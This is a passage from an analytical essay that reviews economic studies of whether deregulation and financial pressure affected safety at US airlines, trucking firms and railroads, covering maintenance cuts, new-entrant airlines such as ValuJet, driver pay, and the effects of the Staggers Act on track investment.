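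Many airlines also did less maintenance when they were short of cash or when they leased the aircraft. An airline has less reason to preserve an aircraft it must return, and more than half of US aircraft transactions after 1984 involved leases. Near the end of a lease, some airlines treated corrosion only as much as necessary and, where the rules allowed, repeated inspections instead of making permanent repairs. The Office of Technology Assessment thought these savings mainly reduced the aircraft's resale value, but nobody had data comparing the safety of leased and owned aircraft.

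This is the best evidence that some airlines cut maintenance to save money. It also fits the spending figures, which fell when profits were low and then recovered. But it does not show how common the cuts were, and much of the work that airlines skipped was not required by federal standards.

Critics also pointed to record fines for maintenance violations at American, Pan Am and Eastern. But the FAA had begun major safety audits in 1984, so it may have found more violations because it looked harder. The Office of Technology Assessment could not calculate a valid violation rate because the FAA had not recorded how much it inspected each airline. GAO thought inspection results could help compare airlines' maintenance, but only if the FAA fixed problems with its data.

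Airlines also hired less experienced pilots. Between 1983 and 1986, the share of newly hired pilots with less than 2,000 hours of flight time rose from 1 to 13 percent at major airlines and from 9 to 29 percent at regional ones. These figures come from the Future Aviation Professionals of America, an organization for aspiring pilots, which had an interest in showing that airlines would hire beginners. Airlines were growing quickly and hired more pilots after 1983 than in the previous 16 years, so a shortage of experienced applicants may explain the change better than cost-cutting.

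It is unclear whether this made flying more dangerous. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, every captain in a large-airline accident since 1976 had more than 2,500 hours of flight time. But new pilots usually start as copilots or flight engineers, so the captains' experience is weak evidence about the risk from inexperienced recruits.

### Paying other companies to do maintenance

Airlines also outsourced more of their maintenance. The outsourced share of maintenance spending rose from 12.5 percent in 1983 to 16 percent in 1986, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. This was mostly because smaller airlines, which outsourced about 40 percent of their maintenance, grew faster than the major airlines, which consistently outsourced about 11 percent.

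Deregulation probably encouraged outsourcing in other ways. As airlines moved to hub networks, their aircraft sometimes needed repairs at airports where they had no mechanics, so they paid other airlines to do the work. By 1988 some US airlines had found that some major maintenance was much cheaper abroad because wages there were low.

Most of the growth in outsourcing came after 1990. Airlines spent 20 percent of their maintenance budgets on outside companies that year and 47 percent, or $7.3 billion, in 2016, according to TWU Local 514's *The Impact of Offshoring Aircraft Maintenance to Foreign Repair Stations* (2018). TWU Local 514, a branch of a transport workers' union, has a reason to oppose outsourcing because it threatens the jobs of airlines' own mechanics, but its figures come from the Department of Transportation.

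An airline that outsources maintenance may pay less for the same repair because the contractor is more efficient. Fatal accidents became much rarer while outsourcing grew, so outsourcing is unlikely to have caused a large loss of safety. The main concern is oversight. Airlines remain responsible for the work and must provide inspectors to check it, but the Office of Technology Assessment warned that they would find contractors harder to monitor than their own mechanics. Contractors may also have been under pressure to work quickly, because GAO's *Aircraft Maintenance* (1990) found that both airline and independent repair stations were operating near capacity.

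## Comparing profitable, struggling and new airlines

Spending totals and engine records mostly describe the whole industry or a few large airlines, so they can hide what happened at the weakest ones. Economists have therefore compared individual airlines. If competition makes airlines careless by reducing their profits, those with the lowest profit margins should have the worst safety records.

### What a comparison within one year removes

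Suppose a profitable airline had 3 accidents per million departures in 1978 and 2 in 1982, while a struggling airline had 3.3 and 2.2. Both rates fell by a third, and better aircraft, the controllers' strike and the recession could all have contributed. But the struggling airline's rate was 10 percent higher in both years, and factors that affected the two airlines equally cannot explain that gap. An analyst who compares airlines only with others flying in the same year does not need to know how much the strike or better aircraft mattered.

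Airlines also differ in ways that can distort comparisons of their safety. Rose estimates that Alaskan airlines had about three and a half times as many accidents per departure as similar airlines elsewhere, and that flights abroad were about 35 percent riskier than domestic ones. If Alaskan airlines also happened to earn less, a careless analyst would blame their finances for accidents caused by the weather. Analysts can control for climate and routes, but they rarely have good data on the skill of an airline's managers or the condition of its aircraft.

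This kind of comparison also cannot measure the effect of deregulation. If competition had made every airline 10 percent more dangerous in 1980, the relative gap between profitable and struggling airlines would have stayed the same. To estimate how competition affected safety through profits, an analyst also needs to know how much competition reduced profits. Rose therefore did not treat the link between profits and accidents as an argument for or against deregulation.

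### Thirty-five airlines over thirty years

Rose's 1990 study covers 35 large scheduled passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Earlier researchers had found no clear link between profits and accidents. Golbe, for example, compared 11 airlines in the 1960s and found that the more profitable ones had slightly more accidents, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The airlines in Rose's data averaged only 1.35 accidents a year each, so a sample as small as Golbe's was unlikely to reveal a moderate effect.

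Rose assumed that accidents follow a Poisson distribution, with an expected number for each airline and year of:

expected accidents = departures × e^(a + b × M + c × X)

The term a differs by year, so the model compares airlines only with others in the same year. M is the airline's operating margin in the previous year, with 5 percent written as 0.05. X stands for the airline's average flight length, the miles it had flown since 1954, its share of international flights and whether it was Alaskan.

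Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident lowers profits in the year it happens, through repairs, claims and lost passengers. Cuts in safety spending also take time to cause accidents. A persistently unsafe airline could still create a misleading link between low profits and accidents, because its earlier accidents would have reduced the previous year's profits. But unexplained accidents in one year barely predicted unexplained accidents in the next, so this was probably not a large problem.

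The estimate of b was −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. A margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher multiplies expected accidents by e^(−0.969 × 0.076), or 0.93. This is about 7 percent fewer accidents, for example 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 14 percent fewer accidents to just under 1 percent more, so the result is significant at the 10 percent level but not quite at the usual 5 percent level.

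The link was stronger for fatal accidents, though Rose could estimate it less precisely. In a later survey, Rose calculated that a margin 5 percentage points higher went with about 5 percent fewer accidents and more than 15 percent fewer fatal ones. The economist William Evans found almost the same effect on total accidents in a 1989 study of about 100 airlines, although his data covered many of the same years and airlines as Rose's.

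If competition had cut every airline's margin by 5 percentage points, total accidents would have risen by about 5 percent. An analyst would need more than two centuries of data on each side of 1978 to have a good chance of detecting an increase that small in the national record. The lack of a break in the trend after 1978 therefore does not contradict Rose's finding.

### Good managers and small airlines

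Some airlines may have better managers, who both increase profits and prevent accidents. More profitable airlines would then tend to have fewer accidents even if extra money never made an airline safer.

Rose tested this by giving each airline its own fixed effect, a constant that captures everything about the airline that never changes. Rose could then check whether an airline had more accidents than its own average after a year in which it earned less than its own average. Permanently excellent managers cannot create a link in this test, because it compares each airline only with itself. The estimated effect of profits became larger and more precise, which is good evidence against the objection. An airline could still have hired worse managers who damaged both its profits and its safety, since a fixed effect does not capture changes over time.

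Rose also estimated the effect separately for airlines of different sizes. The table gives the coefficient on the previous year's margin, with standard errors in brackets. A negative coefficient means that a higher margin was followed by fewer events.

| Airline size | Accidents, without airline fixed effects | Accidents, with airline fixed effects | Incidents, with airline fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
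| Small (under 75,000 departures a year) | −2.28 (1.88) | −2.78 (0.94) | −4.19 (0.46) |
| Medium | −0.85 (0.81) | −1.80 (0.64) | −2.72 (0.16) |
| Large (over 225,000 departures a year) | 0.02 (0.99) | −0.69 (0.58) | 0.73 (0.14) |

With airline fixed effects, a 5-point fall in margin is associated with about 15 percent more accidents at small airlines, 9 percent more at medium ones and 3 percent more at large ones. Only the figure for large airlines could easily be due to chance. There were six large airlines (American, Delta, Eastern, TWA, United and USAir), and the estimates for them are too imprecise to rule out an effect as big as the average for all 35 airlines. In the accident data without fixed effects, Rose could not reject the hypothesis that all three groups responded equally.

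The differences between the groups are much clearer in the incident data, which cover 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. These airlines reported about 87 incidents per million departures, compared with 3 accidents. Lower profits were associated with many more incidents at small and medium airlines, but with slightly fewer at the largest airlines.

Incident counts depend on what airlines choose to report. International flights had only 1 to 5 percent of the incidents that Rose's model predicted for similar domestic flights, probably because the FAA had trouble noticing when airlines failed to report events abroad. If struggling airlines hide more incidents, the true link between financial trouble and incidents at small and medium airlines is stronger than the estimates. The odd result for the largest airlines could mean they reported more thoroughly when they were doing well.

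Rose suggests reasons why finances might affect safety less at a large airline. It can borrow more easily or draw on larger reserves in a bad year. Its safety record is also easier to judge because it makes so many flights, and the FAA may watch it more closely. These explanations fit the theories about scarce cash and reputation, but the data can't show which is right.

Even the small airlines in Rose's study were large by industry standards, because it left out commuter airlines, which lacked reliable financial data. Commuter airlines may have been the most sensitive to a shortage of money. Some evidence suggests that a commuter airline's own choices mattered a great deal to its safety. Rose cites Meyer and Oster's finding that commuter airlines in the network run by Allegheny (later USAir) matched the safety record of jets from 1970 to 1980, while commuter airlines as a whole had a far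 worse record.

### Whether the link survived deregulation

Savage objects that three-quarters of Rose's data come from before deregulation. In the 1960s and 1970s, richer airlines may have been able to buy the safer second generation of jets sooner. Airline fixed effects would not control for this, because an airline's fleet changes over time. Higher profits would still have improved safety in those decades, but the effect could have disappeared once every airline had similar jets.

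Rose had partly checked for this by dividing the data into periods before and after deregulation. The coefficient was negative in both periods, and the two estimates did not differ significantly. However, the standard errors doubled, so the accident data from after 1978 cannot show on their own that the link continued.

The incident data are a better answer to Savage because they all date from after deregulation. Savage accepts that, together with the pilots' survey, they suggest something was wrong at financially stressed airlines in the early 1980s, including some well-known ones. The case for a link under competition therefore depends mainly on six years of reported incidents at small and medium airlines.

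### Later studies of profits and accidents

Several later studies support Rose's finding. Raghavan and Rhoades found a similar pattern in US data for 1955–2002, a period that includes all of Rose's years. Dionne and colleagues found one in Canada for 1976–87, and it was again stronger at small airlines. Noronha and Singal reached a similar conclusion using bond ratings instead of profits, according to Stamolampros (2022) in *Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance*.

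Peter Madsen, a management professor at Brigham Young University (BYU), found instead that accidents were most likely when an airline's financial results were close to its target, which Madsen based on the airline's recent performance. The study covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents. For every 10 percent that an airline's results differed from its target in either direction, an accident became 7 percent less likely, according to a BYU news release. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents.

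Madsen's explanation is that people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realizing it. A manager about to narrowly miss a profit target can close the gap by postponing some work. Postponing work won't help an airline that is far below its target, and an airline far above its target has no need to do it.

This appears to contradict the theory that financial distress makes airlines careless, which predicts that airlines doing much worse than usual will have the worst safety records. But Madsen and Rose measured different things. An airline whose margin falls from 12 to 6 percent is far below its usual results but still financially healthy, while one that loses 5 percent every year may be on target but close to bankruptcy. Airlines may take risks both when they are short of money and when they are close to a goal.

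More recent data do not show a simple link between profitability and accidents either. *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents using zero-inflated and over-dispersed panel data* (Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez, 2024) used quarterly figures for 94 US passenger airlines from 1991 to 2018. In a Poisson model with airline fixed effects, higher margins were associated with more accidents in the next quarter. The coefficient was +0.97, almost the same size as Rose's but with the opposite sign.

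Pérez-Granja and colleagues argue that the Poisson model does not suit these data, because the number of accidents varies more than the model allows and most airlines have none in a typical quarter. They used a zero-inflated model instead, which treats the data as a mixture of two groups. Some quarters have no accidents for certain, with probability F. In the others the number of accidents varies around a mean of λ. The expected number is then:

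(1 − F) × λ

Higher margins raised F, which means fewer accidents, but also raised λ, which means more. The paper concludes that profitable airlines are less likely to have an accident but have more of them once one occurs. The second finding is hard to interpret because only 8 percent of the quarters with an accident had more than one, and because no operating airline has zero risk.

The model's predictions look a little like Madsen's pattern. The expected number of accidents per quarter was 0.05 for the 25 percent of the data with the lowest margins, 0.20 and 0.21 for the two middle groups, and 0.08 for the highest. But these are numbers of accidents, not rates, so the middle groups may simply contain bigger airlines with more flights. The data also include one margin of 5,000 percent, which means the airline's income was 51 times its operating costs. Extreme values like this could distort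 the estimates.

Among the 11 airlines in the same study that had fatal accidents, those with higher margins tended to have fewer deaths. The study found no relationship between margins and incidents, although there was one in Rose's data for 1981–86.

The evidence that struggling airlines were less safe is fairly good for small and medium airlines up to the mid-1980s and mixed after 1990. The link may have weakened as flying became safer, or accidents may have become too rare to reveal it. Researchers have also used different measures of financial health, so their results are hard to compare. Wang, Hofer and Dresner used data for 1991–2008 to examine safety investment as a possible link between finances and accidents. According to Pérez-Granja and colleagues, the study found that airlines that invested more in safety had fewer accidents, but it found no direct link between accidents and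 an airline's financial condition.

### Fuel prices and economic stress

Fuel prices offer another way to study financial pressure, because airlines cannot control them. Stamolampros compared the monthly number of accidents and serious incidents on large US airlines between 1990 and 2014 with economic conditions three months earlier. A 10 percent rise in fuel prices was followed by 8 to 9 percent more accidents and serious incidents, or roughly one more every two months. Accidents and serious incidents also rose after increases in interest rates and stock market volatility. Growth in industrial production made no clear difference.

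Stamolampros then tried to find out whether managers or stressed employees were responsible, using violations of workplace safety rules as a proxy for managers' decisions and employees' online reviews of their airlines as a proxy for stress. Violations per inspection rose after fuel prices and interest rates went up, and they helped to predict accidents, but the reviews did not. However, workplace violations are an indirect measure of how well an airline maintains its aircraft, and the analysis of reviews covered only 80 months, compared with 286 for violations.

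These results are weaker evidence than a comparison of airlines. The study follows the whole industry over time, so anything else that changed along with fuel prices could explain them. The fuel result also appears only with a delay of exactly three months. If the fuel result is right, a sudden rise in costs can make airlines less safe even when competition has not changed.

### Measuring competition directly

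Profits are an imperfect measure of competition, since fuel prices or bad management can also cause an airline to lose money. Some researchers have instead used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the airlines' market shares. A higher index means less competition. Ten airlines with equal shares give an index of 10 × 0.1² = 0.10, while four give 0.25.

Stamolampros included this index and found fewer accidents in months when the industry was more concentrated, but the result was significant only at the 10 percent level. Stamolampros also compared the index with accidents in the same month, and an airline that cut maintenance because of new competition would be unlikely to have more accidents that quickly.

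In a doctoral dissertation, *Aviation Economics*, Sleiman (2021) measured competition using the same index and the combined market shares of the largest four and eight airlines. In data for 1995–2018, passengers involved in accidents suffered fewer injuries when the industry was less competitive. Sleiman suggests that airlines reinvest part of their extra profits in safety. This supports the critics of deregulation, but the number of people hurt in an accident is a poor measure of how well an airline prevents accidents. Mergers also made the industry more concentrated while flying was becoming safer for other reasons, which makes the effect of concentration difficult to isolate.

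The most convincing test would compare routes that gained a competitor with routes that did not. *Low Fares Done Right?*, a paper by Khanna accepted for a 2026 economics conference, makes this comparison for nearly 500 routes that Frontier Airlines entered after becoming an ultra-low-cost airline in 2014. Existing airlines cut their average fares by 7.2 percent, or about $14 a ticket. Khanna measures fares and punctuality, not safety. GAO also reviewed competition and mergers among US airlines in 2026, but it examined the effects on consumers and efficiency rather than safety.

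It would be very hard to use Khanna's method to study safety because accidents are so rare. If each of 500 routes had four departures a day, there would be about 730,000 departures a year and, at 3 accidents per million departures, about two accidents a year. Airlines also use the same mechanics, pilots and aircraft on many routes, so a competitor on one route could affect safety on all the others. A study of routes could miss this effect entirely.

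### New airlines in the early 1980s

Critics had also warned about inexperienced new airlines. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins compared established airlines with 19 new jet airlines from 1979 to 1986. A passenger's risk of death per flight was 1 in 11.8 million on the established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on the new ones, almost 14 times as high.

Rose points out that 16 of the 19 new airlines had no passenger deaths and the other three had one fatal accident each, so three crashes produced that result. The new airlines made so few flights that each crash had a large effect on their combined rate. If the three crashes were equally deadly, one fewer would have cut the risk to 1 in 1.3 million, and two fewer would have cut it to 1 in 2.6 million.

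Chance is still not a very good explanation for the three crashes. Even if each one killed everyone aboard, the new airlines can have made no more than about 2.6 million flights (3 × 870,000). Established airlines had 0.22 fatal accidents per million departures in 1979–85, according to Oster and Zorn, so we would expect:

2.6 × 0.22 = 0.57 fatal accidents

Three or more fatal crashes would happen by chance only about one time in 50. The new airlines as a group probably had a higher risk of fatal accidents, but three crashes are too few to show how much higher, and they are weak evidence about the other 16 airlines.

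The answer also depends on which airlines count as new. World Airlines had two accidents in 1981–85 on so few scheduled flights that its accident rate was 51 per million departures. Studies of fatal accidents treat it as a new entrant because it had just begun scheduled service between states, but it had flown charters before deregulation. Most studies also group Pacific Southwest Airlines, which had flown within California since 1948, with truly new airlines such as People Express.

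Studies that count all accidents do not find that new airlines were worse:

- Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones over 1982–85. They found no significant difference in accidents or FAA inspection results, and weak evidence that the new airlines spent relatively more on maintenance and had fewer near-collisions.
- Evans studied 105 airlines and found that new ones had about 44 percent as many accidents per departure as similar established ones. The result held whether or not he included former charter and intrastate airlines. Evans thought that regulators might have watched new airlines more closely.
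- Oster and Zorn found no significant difference on five of six measures, including total accidents and passenger deaths per boarding. The exception was fatal accidents, which were about four times as common on the newer airlines, at 0.90 per million departures.

Kanafani and Keeler's results also have a classification problem. According to Savage, they counted Braniff and Continental as new airlines because both had restarted after bankruptcy, although they allowed for differences between those two and the rest. They classed Southwest as new and Pacific Southwest as established, even though both had begun by flying within a single state. Accident rates also varied enormously among their 25 new airlines, so they could have detected only a very large average difference between new and established airlines.

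Inexperience might explain why new airlines had more fatal accidents without having more accidents overall. In Rose's data, each additional billion miles an airline had flown was associated with about 22 percent fewer fatal accidents, and experienced airlines also reported fewer incidents. Experience had no clear effect on total accidents. Oster and Zorn found that pilot error caused 0.60 accidents per million departures on the newer airlines and 0.16 on the former trunk airlines, which might mean that the newer airlines' pilots had less experience or training. However, the most experienced airlines were also mostly big and old, so other differences could be responsible.

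Total accidents are much less subject to chance than fatal ones, so they are better evidence, and they suggest that new airlines in the early 1980s were not generally careless. A few may have been much more dangerous than the rest.

### New airlines in the 1990s and ValuJet

Most of these new airlines had gone out of business by 1991, and others replaced them. Savage compared 14 new jet airlines with the established ones over 1991–95:

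| Events per 100,000 departures | Established jet airlines | New jet airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and incidents | 5.05 | 7.59 |
| Near-collisions in the air | 0.99 | 1.70 |
| Pilot deviations | 2.46 | 1.48 |

Savage used the 50 percent gap in accidents and incidents to estimate deaths. The new airlines' pilots, however, broke air traffic rules or instructions less often. All of these differences were statistically significant. The new airlines made so few flights that their figures are based on only about 55 accidents and incidents, 12 near-collisions and 11 pilot deviations over the five years. Savage calls this a quick analysis. It does not control for where the airlines flew, which affects how often aircraft come close to each other, and an airline involved in a near-collision was not necessarily to blame.

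A 1996 GAO audit of the FAA's inspection program supports the first result. According to Savage, the audit found that jet airlines with less than five years' experience had a higher rate of incidents than older ones and faced FAA enforcement action more often. The more frequent enforcement could be the result of closer inspection. Closer inspection less easily explains the higher incident rate, though that rate also depends on incidents being reported.

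In 1996 a DC-9 flown by ValuJet, one of the 14 new airlines, caught fire in flight and crashed near Miami. Reports of maintenance irregularities and of problems on earlier flights followed, and ValuJet suspended operations. The crash led to a public dispute between Mary Schiavo, the former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, and the heads of the department and the FAA. Senior FAA officials resigned or retired.

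ValuJet became the best-known example of a dangerous new airline, but one crash, like the three in the early 1980s, is too few to give a reliable accident rate. At 145,000 departures a year, one fatal accident in five years gives the new airlines a rate of about 1.4 per million departures, four times the average for large airlines in 1992–96. Without it, their rate would have been zero. The 50 percent difference in accidents and incidents, which comes from the years before the crash, is stronger evidence about new airlines in general.

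The ValuJet case also exposed weaknesses in the FAA's oversight. GAO's 1996 audit listed 31 of its own reports since 1985 that had criticized the FAA's inspection programs. Schiavo thought the FAA's legal duty to promote aviation had made the agency too friendly with the airlines it inspected, and the government removed that duty after the crash. The FAA had certified ValuJet and was responsible for inspecting it, so the crash was partly what Moses and Savage call a type II failure. But deregulation allowed new airlines to enter so easily, and an airline with little experience and no established reputation depends more than others on inspectors to catch its mistakes.

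## Repeating the test in trucking and rail

Congress deregulated trucking in July 1980 and railroads in October, so the two industries went through the same recession and the same fall in fuel prices. They differ from airlines, and from each other, in who pays for accidents.

A trucking firm bears little of the harm its trucks can do. *Safety Regulation* (Savage 1999) reports that almost 5,000 people a year were dying in US truck crashes in the late 1990s, and that 87 percent of them were pedestrians or people in other vehicles. These people were not the trucking firm's customers and could not take their business elsewhere. Belzer, a labor economist at Wayne State University, told a House committee that unsafe trucking is an externality because freight prices leave out the danger to the public. Most trucking firms also have eight or fewer drivers, Land Line reports, so one bad crash could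 cost more than a firm's insurance and assets combined. If competition makes firms careless in any industry, it should do so in trucking.

A railroad has more to lose from an accident than a trucking company does. American freight railroads own, build and maintain nearly all the track they use, as Jefferies, the head of their trade association, told Congress in 2023. A derailment wrecks the railroad's own cars and track and blocks its other trains. Good track also lets a railroad run faster and heavier trains, so it would pay for some of that track even if derailments cost nothing.

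### Three ways the 1980 Act could change truck crashes

Early research on trucking asked only whether lower freight rates would make firms spend less on safety. Traynor and McCarthy (1991), in *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, added two other effects. The Motor Carrier Act removed restrictions on the routes trucks could take, and it changed how many miles firms drove in total. The three effects fit into a simple identity:

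crashes = crashes per mile × miles per shipment × number of shipments

Suppose, with invented numbers, that lower rates lead firms to cut safety spending and crashes per mile rise by 10 percent. Suppose also that trucks no longer have to take roundabout routes, so a typical trip shrinks from 600 miles to 500. Each shipment then causes about 8 percent fewer crashes (1.10 × 500/600 = 0.92). But if cheaper trucking also increases the number of shipments by 20 percent, total crashes rise by 10 percent. A critic of deregulation could correctly cite the rise in crashes per mile or in total crashes, and a supporter could correctly cite the fall in crashes per shipment.

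Traynor and McCarthy estimated their model with accident data. They concluded that deregulation did not make the highways more dangerous and may have made them safer.

Alexander describes how falling wages could also have improved safety. Workers usually demand higher pay for dangerous jobs, so a firm that buys better equipment or training can pay its drivers less. When wages fell after 1980, firms may have had to offer safer trucks to keep their drivers. Alexander also doubts that owner-operators, who drive their own trucks, would skimp on safety, since their future income depends on delivering safely and on time. That argument is weaker for an owner-operator about to go out of business.

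### Truck crashes before and after 1980

*Deregulation and Safety* (Savage, 2003) reports that the number of fatal truck crashes stayed roughly constant after deregulation while truck mileage doubled. The fatal crash rate per mile therefore fell by about half. Much of that improvement came from changes outside trucking firms: more people wore seat belts, fewer drove drunk, cars protected their occupants better and ambulances provided better care.

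Comparing trucks with other vehicles removes many of these influences. In a doctoral thesis, *The effect of the 1980 Motor Carrier Reform Act on highway safety*, Traynor found that the Act made trucks safer relative to other vehicles. Savage's figures also show that the fatal crash rate fell faster for large trucks than for all vehicles. A change in the speed limit or the price of fuel would distort this comparison only if it affected trucks and cars differently. Higher fuel prices might, because a family can cancel a vacation when gasoline is expensive, but a trucker still has to deliver the freight.

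The comparison cannot control for safety laws that applied only to trucks. Congress passed three, in 1982, 1984 and 1986. They tightened vehicle standards, paid for more safety audits and roadside inspections, and created a national commercial driver's license, which stopped drivers from holding licenses in several states to get around a suspension. In Moses and Savage's terms, the government increased B, safety oversight, just as competition was changing E, the firms' incentives. The trucking record therefore shows what happened when competition and enforcement both increased.

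Some studies compared places instead. Traynor found that deregulation reduced accident rates in California. Alexander thought this result might not apply to the whole country and pooled data from the states, holding each state's characteristics constant. Alexander also argued for controlling for vehicle inspections and speed-limit enforcement, because deregulation may have encouraged drivers to make more deliveries by driving faster and longer.

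Pooling the states deals with lasting differences between them, such as mountain roads or bad winters, but not by itself with national changes. The 1980 Act took effect in every state at once, and fuel prices fell in every state at once too, so an analyst has to measure fuel prices directly or risk crediting the Act with their effects. Trucking within a single state might provide a better test. Traynor and McCarthy (1993), in *Economic-Regulation and Highway Safety in the Trucking Industry*, note that many states reduced or ended their own trucking regulation in the years after the Act. An analyst could compare states that had done so with those that had not yet.

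The trucking industry became safer overall even though some of its new entrants were more dangerous. The number of truckers with ICC licenses about doubled between 1980 and 1986, reaching 36,948. Savage cites research by Corsi and Fanara showing that many of the new firms were small and had worse safety records than average.

Employee injuries changed less than crashes did. Savage (2004), in *Trends in Transportation Employee Injuries Since Economic Deregulation*, compared transport workers with people in similar manufacturing jobs from 1973 to 2001. Injury rates in trucking were very stable throughout.

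### Weak finances and union contracts

The best evidence for the critics comes from comparing trucking firms with each other. *Economic regulation, work relations, and accident rates in the United States* (1992), a study from Virginia Tech, examined how firms' finances related to their preventable accidents in 1975–76 and again in 1985–86. Its hypothesis was that financially weak firms would cut costs in dangerous ways once they faced more competition, but that union contracts would limit this by making work rules hard for managers to change.

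After deregulation, the link between finances and accidents became stronger at unionized firms and at firms that used owner-operators. It became weaker at nonunion firms, a result not predicted in the study. Perhaps the weakest and most dangerous nonunion firms had closed by 1985, or perhaps nonunion managers had always been free to cut corners and so had less reason to change. The data covered only two pairs of years, which is too few to show whether either explanation is right.

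These results resemble Rose's for small and medium airlines. Like hers, they cannot show whether accidents rose overall, but they suggest that some firms hurt by competition became less safe while the industry's average improved.

### Driver pay and working hours

An airline short of money can postpone an overhaul, but a trucking firm can probably save the most on its drivers, and a cut in their pay would not appear in any safety budget. Traynor and McCarthy report a consensus that deregulation lowered freight rates and wages and reduced the extra earnings that firms and the drivers' union had received under regulation.

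Lower pay could cause crashes by making drivers work longer. Long-haul drivers usually earn a fixed amount per mile. Suppose a driver needs $1,000 a week and averages 50 miles an hour. At 50 cents a mile, the driver has to drive 2,000 miles, which takes 40 hours. At 40 cents, it takes 2,500 miles and 50 hours, plus any unpaid time waiting to load. Ju and Belzer argue that better-paid drivers worry less about their income and have less reason to inflate their hours, according to The Regulatory Review's *Can Increased Trucker Salaries Lead to Safer Roadways?* (2024). In theory, though, lower pay could also lead some drivers to work less, because each extra hour earns them less.

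Pay also affects who takes the job. A firm that pays badly may lose its experienced drivers and have to keep hiring beginners.

The main early study is *Paying for Safety* (Belzer, Rodriguez and Sedo, 2002), a report for the federal agency that regulates truck safety. The report called driver pay "an extremely strong predictor of driver safety", according to Truck News' *Driver pay linked to safety*. In its best-known case, J.B. Hunt, a large trucking company, decided in 1996 to raise its drivers' pay per mile by more than a third. A year after the raise, accidents had fallen significantly, according to Transport Topics' *Study Links Driver Pay to Safety*.

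Belzer's description of the J.B. Hunt results in Overdrive's *Safety's price* suggests that whom the company hired affected safety more than how many hours its drivers worked. The raise of about 10 cents a mile lowered the probability of a crash by only 2 percent, while a 10 percent increase in starting base pay lowered it by as much as 34 percent. The company also attracted drivers who were older, more often married and more stable. If most of the benefit came from these new recruits, J.B. Hunt may have drawn safe drivers away from other companies.

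The same problem affects comparisons across firms. Land Line reports Belzer's later finding that crashes were 3 percent lower for every 1 percent increase in pay, with a smaller effect among firms with eight or fewer drivers. If that held for the whole industry, a 10 percent pay cut would increase crashes by roughly a third. Wages did fall after 1980, yet trucks became safer relative to other vehicles. Stricter enforcement and better equipment may have outweighed a large effect of pay. Pay may also matter less across an industry, because one firm can improve its record by hiring the best drivers away from its rivals, which an entire industry cannot do. An industry can still lose good drivers to construction or factory work, so a general pay cut probably does increase crashes, but by less than 3 percent for every 1 percent cut.

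*Compensation and crash incidence*, which used a national survey of drivers' wages, argues that regulators have neglected these economic causes. It notes that fatal truck and bus crashes per mile rose by 33 percent between 2009 and 2019. That increase is worrying, but it began almost thirty years after deregulation and is measured from a recession year.

Trucking companies that cut safety are most likely to do it through drivers' pay and working hours. Researchers have good evidence that better-paid drivers crash less, but much less evidence that the wage cuts after 1980 caused additional crashes.

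### Railroads under regulation

Railroad safety deteriorated before deregulation. The industry had been getting safer for decades, but accidents began to increase in the mid-1960s. Savage blames the railroads' finances. Regulation prevented them from cutting prices to compete with trucks and barges, and made them keep running trains on rural lines that had lost most of their traffic. The Penn Central, which made up a fifth of the industry, went bankrupt.

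Railroads that were short of money neglected their track, just as heavier freight cars were putting more strain on it. Broken rails caused more and more derailments. Between 1975 and 1978, the rate of collisions and derailments caused by bad track rose by two-thirds. GAO's *Federal Railroad Administration's New Approach to Railroad Safety* (1997) also describes years of falling profits that led railroads to put off maintenance.

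This is some of the clearest evidence that scarce cash reduces safety. It also complicates the critics' case, because economic regulation and competition were both among the causes of the shortage. Trucks, barges and pipelines were taking the railroads' business, and regulation stopped the railroads from responding.

### Profits, track and accidents after the Staggers Act

Railroads' finances improved considerably after 1980. Their average return on investment rose from about 2 percent in the 1970s to around 7 percent, according to *Impact of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980*, a paper from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety. Conrail, which the government had created from the Penn Central, made its first profit in 1981. The government sold it to the public in 1987 at $28 a share, and two other railroads bought it in 1999 at $115 a share.

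GAO's figures show how the industry changed. The track and staffing figures cover only the largest freight railroads.

| Measure | 1976 | 1995 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train accidents | 10,248 | 2,619 | −74% |
| Train accidents per million train-miles | 13.2 | 3.9 | −70% |
| Deaths per million train-miles | 2.10 | 1.71 | −19% |
| Miles of track | 304,100 | 180,419 | −41% |
| Track and structures workers per 100 miles of track | 29 | 22 | −22% |

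Deaths fell much less than accidents because railroads control few of the causes of death. In 1995, 94 percent of the people who died were trespassers or were killed in collisions at road crossings. In the 1970s the federal government also began paying 90 percent of the cost of crossing gates and lights, so railroad spending was not the main reason crossings became safer. Train accidents are a better measure of how carefully railroads operated.

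Savage finds that the largest railroads' inflation-adjusted capital spending per mile of track rose considerably from 1982. Part of the increase came from having less track. A railroad that gives up 41 percent of its track can spend 69 percent more on each remaining mile without increasing its budget. Return on investment can likewise rise because a company earns more or because it gets rid of assets that earned nothing. The FRA paper cites an estimate by Carl Martland that competition made railroads pass on about 80 percent of their productivity savings to customers, with little effect on their total operating income.

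So deregulation clearly raised railroads' returns and their investment per mile of track. Whether it raised their operating margins is less certain. Either way, the railroads could now pay for track they couldn't afford before.

The smaller workforce is harder to interpret. Machines had cut the crew needed to replace railroad ties from 7 to 15 people down to 3 to 5, so fewer workers could maintain the same track. But FRA inspectors told GAO about one large railroad whose track had deteriorated until it barely met federal standards, and another that had too few people to test and repair its signals. Union officials blamed staff cuts. The railroads replied that any harm would show up in the accident figures. Accidents caused by track or signal defects were still falling, but by only 2 percent a year after 1987, compared with 10 percent before.

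Some of the improvement came from sorting fewer cars in rail yards rather than from maintenance. Savage reports that 70 percent of collisions and 60 percent of derailments happen in yards or on sidings. Railroads began running more trains that carry one cargo from origin to destination without sorting, and yard work fell from 30 percent of train-miles to about 11 percent. If those accident shares applied in the 1970s, this change alone would have cut the accident rate by about a third. The actual rate of collisions and derailments fell by three-quarters from its 1978 peak.

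### Profits or inspectors

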